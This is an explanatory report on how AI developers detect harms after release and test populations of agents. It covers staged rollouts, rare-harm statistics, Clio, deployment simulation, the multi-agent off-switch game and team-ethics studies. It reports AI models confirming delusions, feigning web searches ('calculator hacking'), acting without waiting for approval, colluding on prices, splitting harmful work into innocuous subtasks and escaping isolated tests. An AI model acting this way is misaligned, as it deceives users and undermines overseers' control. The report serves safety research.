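Staged release began as a way to limit misuse. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Before the largest model's release, people rated its text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest model's at 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the largest model, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

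Those stages could slow the spread of GPT-2 but not reverse it, because anyone could download and keep the weights. A leak can also cut a planned delay short. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

When a model runs only on the company's servers, as GPT-4o did, the company can withdraw it. It can also give the new version to a random share of users and compare them with everyone else. The difficulty is that serious harms are rare. Let p₁ be the old rate of harmful conversations and p₂ the new one. The number of conversations needed in each group is about

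n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size.

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 23.5 million |

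A large company could easily collect the number of conversations in the second row, since 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was about 5 million people. But the formula holds only if conversations are independent. If each person contributes 20 conversations, and harmfulness has a correlation of 0.05 between conversations by the same person, the company needs nearly twice as many conversations.

If a new version doubles the rate of a rare harm, a trial large enough to detect the change should also produce about two dozen extra cases. With 235,000 conversations in each group, the company should expect about 24 harmful ones with the old version and 47 with the new. The extra number is about the same for any rare harm, because a rarer harm needs a proportionally larger trial. Whether that is acceptable for finding the problem early depends on how severe the harm is. It may be for bad advice,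 but it would not be for deaths.

Companies now often release a new model to selected groups of users first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in phases with stronger safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the July launch came after the US administration asked for a delay. In September 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra only to businesses so that they could fix security weaknesses (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). Later that month, Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

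Such stages give defenders a head start against hackers, but they are a poor way to find a problem like sycophancy. Businesses fixing their software are unlikely to ask for advice about a divorce, and they are not a random sample that the company could compare with its other users.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

Nobody could read hundreds of thousands of conversations, and users would not want a company's staff to try. Aggregate usage analysis studies patterns across very many conversations without people reading them one by one. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose:

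1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, as Lai and colleagues did with Moltbook posts, and sorts similar summaries into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
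5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from this kind of output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. Tamkin and colleagues cannot mathematically guarantee privacy because the output is free text, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection. They audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

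They also tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum cluster size and final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. One investigation found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across them revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. Clio also found accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some abuse that a search for repeated text would have missed.

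A reviewer could not have found the spam network by reading any one conversation. The accounts were easy to group because they were all doing the same thing. Clio would probably be less effective against agents that split a harmful project into tasks that look different, as coordinators did in the Hugging Face attack, because those tasks could end up in separate clusters. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

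Anthropic has used Clio when it did not know what to expect, such as after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024 and before that year's US elections. Clio also exposed gaps in Anthropic's other safeguards. In one cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the existing classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations.

### Measuring distorted beliefs and distress

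Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for a harm similar to the one in the GPT-4o update. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

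In about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), Claude confirmed delusions or made up information in ways that had severe potential to distort beliefs. About 1 in 300 conversations showed that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

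Sharma and colleagues also checked what users wrote for signs that distortion had happened, not just a risk of it. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent text it wrote in a way that did not reflect their values, and many said they regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates because few people return to a conversation to report how things turned out.

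The severity ratings are less certain than the number of conversations suggests. The larger model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, two random ratings would be that close 62.5% of the time. A model can be within one level and still rate a moderate case as severe, which matters when severe cases are so rare.

In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This evidence from another company's users supports OpenAI's explanation for its failed update, and is a good reason not to treat approval ratings as a measure of safety.

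OpenAI published figures on users in distress in October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder converted the weekly shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
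| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The figures for messages about suicide also include less explicit signs, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for users. OpenAI's rates cannot be compared with Anthropic's either, because Anthropic's count conversations.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change results for events this rare. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 11 messages in every 10,000, of which about one is genuine. If the true rate doubled, the flagged rate would rise by 8%, and a trial would need about 2.2 million messages in each group to detect the increase, compared with 235,000 with a perfect classifier. OpenAI does not give its classifier's error rates with these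 figures.

The figures also do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. Any group this large will include people in crisis, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were in crisis. For a developer, the more useful finding is OpenAI's estimate that responses fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often after an update to GPT-5. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the remaining failure rate depends on who is judging.

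### Tests built from real usage

OpenAI responded to these findings by adding emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. In 2026 it also turned users' conversations into a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and count the known kinds to forecast how common they will be after release. OpenAI can then check its forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations.

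Williams and colleagues tested this method with about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5 series. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those types, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

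For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer for 11 of 20 types of misbehavior. It did better on the types whose rates had changed substantially, coming closer for 8 of 11. The simulation is therefore mainly useful for warning of changes, and OpenAI had no such warning in April 2025.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test system and the real one. The method still seems able to find new problems, since it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced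 it.

These tests are also hard for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from traditional tests.

This method would probably have exposed the GPT-4o problem if the graders had looked for sycophancy, because the sample would have included requests for personal advice as often as real users made them. It could still miss harm that builds up over a conversation, because the new model writes only one reply and an older model wrote the earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude might distort someone's beliefs, the risk usually grew over the conversation. OpenAI tried generating several replies in early trials and saw no noticeable improvement in its forecasts, but those forecasts covered other kinds of misbehavior.

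Williams and colleagues also replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using another model to imitate the tools. A model asked to pick out the real session chose wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance. But imitating hundreds of peer agents is harder than imitating a tool. If a replay reuses the peers' original messages, the peers cannot respond to what the new model does.

### Limits of watching after release

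Monitoring finds a problem only after it has reached someone, and the GPT-4o update had reached all of ChatGPT's users before OpenAI was sure anything was wrong. Usage-based tests reduce this delay for common problems, but OpenAI says they cannot measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A model can also do damage before it has any customers, as OpenAI's research model did in July 2026. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and testing. The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers also test each new version for at least ten days before using it internally, and perhaps eventually for 90. It notes that problems involving swarms of agents, memory and long tasks are hard to bring out in short periods.

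Slow effects are hard to trace even with long-running data. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for harm became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. No group of users had kept the old model, so the researchers could not compare such a group with users of the new ones.

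A company could keep a random group of users on an older version for a year. That would separate the effect of the new model from changes in who uses it, though it would deny the group any safety improvements. It would also miss effects that reach both groups, such as the feedback loops that begin when a model's output changes what everyone reads.

Each company also sees only its own traffic. Anthropic cannot tell whether a person who stopped confiding in Claude recovered or moved to ChatGPT, and Tamkin and colleagues point out that someone could hide a harmful project by splitting it among different companies' models. Outside researchers usually see even less. They can run the replay test on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts made with it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made with OpenAI's recent data.

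A developer's records are least complete when its agents deal with agents running on other companies' models. If a buyer's agent runs on GPT and a seller's on Claude, OpenAI's log can include the messages between them and the buyer's instructions, but not the seller's instructions. In a market like the one Lee tested, with a different company's model behind each of the four sellers, each developer would see only one seller responding to public prices. To find out whether the four were keeping prices high together, someone would have to combine the developers' records or run the models together before release.

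## Proposals for testing populations of agents

A mathematical result and an experiment, both from 2026, give good reasons to doubt that individually safe agents always make a safe group, which is a reason to run agents together before release.

### Agents that wait for approval only when alone

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as a game in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much the person values the action. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person will stop a harmful action and allow a good one.

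Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) extend the off-switch game to several agents in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. They call an agent individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, waiting is worth at least as much to it as acting or switching off. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, each agent values waiting at least as highly as its other options. They count only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random.

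Let u be the value of an action, and suppose the person allows it with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a higher β means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of u has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent therefore waits if it is unsure of its action or trusts the person's judgement. In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Each agent would wait if it were alone, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5.

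If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ in total. When agent 2 is going to act anyway, agent 1's campaign changes the total by

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂.

Agent 1 expects z to average 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit is now 0.16, so agent 1 acts. The same calculation leads agent 2 to act too, and the only equilibrium is for both to launch their campaigns without asking. Each acts because, if it waits, the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign.

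Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the values of the agents' actions simply add up, because z then equals u₁. They call that case "knife-edge", but small departures from it do not affect every agent. An agent with a μ of 0.4 stops waiting if running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, but still waits if the extra is only 0.05.

The advertising example also depends on the manager being a poor overseer. With β at 1, the manager approves a campaign with a value of 1 only 73% of the time. If the manager always chose the best option, neither agent could gain by acting first. The agents are equations, not language models, so the proof shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

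An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do. A tester who ran the pair once might see only the better equilibrium, in which both wait.

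### Teams that drop an ethical concern

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of their copies on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicts with ethics. Ten were consulting assignments based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. In the other two, agents wrote software, in one case to recommend news articles, some of them fake, and in the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

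With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics. The table gives the change in the ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a team replaced a single agent.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more consulting assignments than teams did, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Another model graded the consulting proposals, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of them without knowing which came from teams. The people also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

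Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent reviewed and approved it, although the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm. Attackers can exploit the same division of labour. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks for other copies of Claude.

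Some of the gap may reflect skill. Nobody could fully satisfy both goals in the software tasks, so a team that was better at business would tend to lose points on ethics. The gap also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4's was similarly large, but the two GPT models had no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that better training of the individual model can remove most of the problem on some tasks. But Opus 4.5's gap in news recommendations was unchanged, and Shen and colleagues could discover this only by running teams.

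### What a population test has to specify

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, say that a simulation should include the agents' surroundings, their means of communication, and any monitoring or access controls, as well as the agents themselves. Changing any of these can change the result, so a report of a population test should specify at least six things:

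| Feature | What to specify | An earlier result that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of models | Models, instructions, tools and memory | Claude sellers colluded most with one another but made mixed markets less collusive |
| Number of agents | The size tested, and sizes above and below it | Llama groups switched words at six agents |
| Contacts | Who can reach whom, and what each agent sees | GPT-4o groups switched words when agents had only four neighbours |
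| Shared resources | Servers, files, budgets and their limits | Agents flooded a shared job queue |
| Duration | Length of each run, and what remains afterwards | The all-Claude town had no flagged violations for nine days |
| Group outcome | What counts as failure for the whole group | A count of crimes missed the lies in that town |

These features matter more in some tasks than in others. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consulting organisations of 3 to 16 agents, with different structures and connections, and found that the structure made little difference to the gap. The agents' instructions mattered more, and organisations scored lower when more of their agents were told to ignore ethics.

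Agents in a test should have the same instructions and tools they will have when deployed. In their 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues warn that a new tool or a reworded prompt effectively makes a different agent, so they suggest trying several wordings with the same meaning. The test population should probably also include a faulty or hostile agent. In research they cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

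### Why a thousand agents can be one observation

If a tester runs 1,000 agents together once, the run counts as one observation, because the unit of replication is the group. If 300 of the agents cheat, all 300 may have copied a single early act of cheating that might not happen in a second run.

Let τ² be the variance between runs in the share of agents that cheat, and s² the variance among agents within a run. If a tester averages the results of R runs with N agents each, the variance of that average is

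(τ² + s²/N) / R.

Adding agents reduces only the second term. With illustrative values of 0.2 for τ and 0.5 for s, the standard errors are:

| Design | Total agents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 agents | 1,000 | 20 percentage points |
| 20 runs of 50 agents | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 20 runs of 1,000 agents | 20,000 | 4.5 points |

Twenty runs of 50 agents are far more informative than one run of 1,000, if groups of 50 behave like groups of 1,000. The naming game had tipping points at particular group sizes, so a tester should check that assumption with at least a few large runs.

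Often the outcome is a yes or no for the whole group, such as whether it formed a cartel. If n runs have no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If ten runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% takes about 60 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If a new model raises the failure rate from 10% to 30%, an 80% chance of detecting the change requires about 60 runs of each version. Anthropic's 120 episodes per model on the contested server are enough for that comparison, but a single run of each simulated town is not. Shen and colleagues used 15 runs for each consulting assignment and 50 for each software task.

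These calculations assume that the runs are separate. That assumption failed in July 2026, when the agents in about 1,200 of OpenAI's individual hacking tests found one another. Those tests therefore count as one large run when measuring how often agents cheat.

Even with enough runs, a simulation may differ from real use. Reid and colleagues suggest in their 2025 guidance that organisations multiply the failure rate they observe by a safety factor, using a larger factor when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of five, a 2% failure rate would become 10%. But if a test found no failures, the result would be zero whatever the factor. Multiplying the highest plausible failure rate would be safer. After 60 clean runs that rate is about 5%, so a factor of five would give 25%. The choice of factor is a judgement, and no one has measured how far population tests understate failures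 in use.

### Who would run the tests

The proposals differ mainly in who controls the agents. Hammond and colleagues set out a research agenda that calls for new ways to detect and reduce multi-agent risks and for more collaboration with other fields. Others have since suggested more specific procedures.

Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to find the rules of interaction that cause a group failure. Their method has five stages: choose a risk, propose rules that could produce it, see whether it appears in a controlled group, test ways to prevent it, and compare the results with how agents behave in real use. They applied the method to herding, where agents converge on the same items because of what others chose. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items, shown in a random order each time, and decided which to endorse.

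The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items. Likes affected their choices only among those items, and many likes worked no better than a few. Someone who controlled the ranking could therefore direct the whole population's attention without writing persuasive content. The experiment isolates a cause well, but it is a weak example of a failure that requires a population, because the agents had no memory between decisions and a tester could have found the effect of position with one copy and a shuffled list.

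Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend four stages of testing for an organisation that controls all its agents: simple simulations, an isolated test with realistic constraints, a small pilot, and full use with monitoring. Each stage carries more risk to the outside world than the last, so the organisation should explain any unexpected result before starting the next stage. They caution that the extra human supervision in a pilot may hide coordination problems that would appear without it.

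This procedure does not work when agents belong to different companies, because no company can put a rival's agent in its own test environment. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that companies sharing a marketplace agree to mandatory joint tests and share the results. If that is impossible, a company can build substitutes for the other agents, perhaps from copies of its own. Lee's mixed markets illustrate the weakness of such substitutes. On the open internet, where agents meet unfamiliar ones, Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any other agent may be hostile and to test against attacks.

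Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) relies more on market design than on tests. It proposes that agents trade in controlled economies with audits, reputations and rules for transactions. Reid and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as a delay before a deal takes effect and an automatic pause when many agents act in unison. These measures could limit the damage from a failure that no tester foresaw. But designers would probably still need to run populations of agents with and without them to learn whether a delay helps or when a pause should begin.

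### Current practice and official requirements

In August 2026, Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in developers' system cards apart from Vending-Bench Arena. OpenAI's later message-board test of GPT-6 Astra had only one live agent. Anthropic's experiments with shared queues and servers are much closer to population tests, but Anthropic published them as research rather than as a standard that a model must meet before release.

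Official requirements concentrate on individual models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) says the EU's AI Act includes duties on model evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reporting, with more for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can create this risk. A developer could test for these tendencies with only one live copy and scripted partners.

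Raza and colleagues propose a system that scores both single agents and groups on the sequence of actions they take. An agent or group gets the lowest safety score if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. This threshold would catch a group whose members often break rules, but it could miss Anthropic's flooded queue, where each request was harmless by itself. To detect the flooding, the system would need a separate measure of what happened to the queue.

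The Australian report offers guidance but no policy recommendations. For now, developers largely decide for themselves whether to test a population before release.

### Cost, unknown partners and dangerous tests

The number of runs required is a serious objection. If each of the six features in the specification had just three settings, there would be 729 combinations, and testing each one 60 times would take almost 44,000 runs. Reid and colleagues add that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents.

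Theory can help testers choose which principles to try in a population of agents. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a game in which AI agents run farms, trade hops and barley to make beer, and decide how much beer to give to people, each following a short list of written principles. A farm that keeps all its beer is twice as likely to acquire another farm as one that gives away half, so generosity tends to die out. Simulating every possible list of principles would take too long, so Chassang used equations to find promising ones.

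The equations for a very large population favoured a strict rule, under which agents share with people and trade only with agents that follow the same rule. In a simulation with language models, the strict rule outlasted simple generosity but eventually collapsed. According to a second set of equations, for small populations with frequent changes, it collapsed because strict agents that become a minority have few partners left to trade with. Those equations favoured a more flexible rule, under which agents share and enforce sharing only when enough others do. This rule worked better in the simulation than the alternatives.

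Chassang's theory made many runs unnecessary, but it took a simulation to expose the weakness of its first answer. The game also lets agents read one another's principles before trading, which agents from different companies usually cannot do. Large developers may find the cost easier to accept than it appears from these numbers. OpenAI was already running at least 20,000 agents in July 2026, so much of its extra cost might come from keeping groups separate and measuring what each group does.

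Another objection is that nobody knows which agents a new model will meet. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test with a handful of competitors but six months later faces dozens, with new strategies and faster responses. Developers can reduce this problem by testing against a wide range of partners and updating that range based on monitoring after release. They can also keep one test group unchanged, so that a different result points to a change in the model rather than in its partners. No set of partners can prove that a model is safe with every other agent, but a single run in which a group forms a cartel proves that such collusion is possible.

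A population test that gives hundreds of capable agents a way to communicate and a reason to misbehave might also cause the harm it was meant to prevent. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test of agents that OpenAI meant to work alone, so avoiding population tests would not remove this danger. A planned test at least lets the tester prepare for coordination. Before running any agents, people can take the model's role and try to break out of the test environment, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The first runs can use few agents with few tools, a fixed time limit, and a stop command that also reaches any agents that those agents have started.

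Strong isolation makes a test safer but less realistic, because it keeps out real customers, live websites and other companies' agents. Failures that depend on these will appear only in a pilot or in full use, where they can affect people who did not agree to take part in a test.
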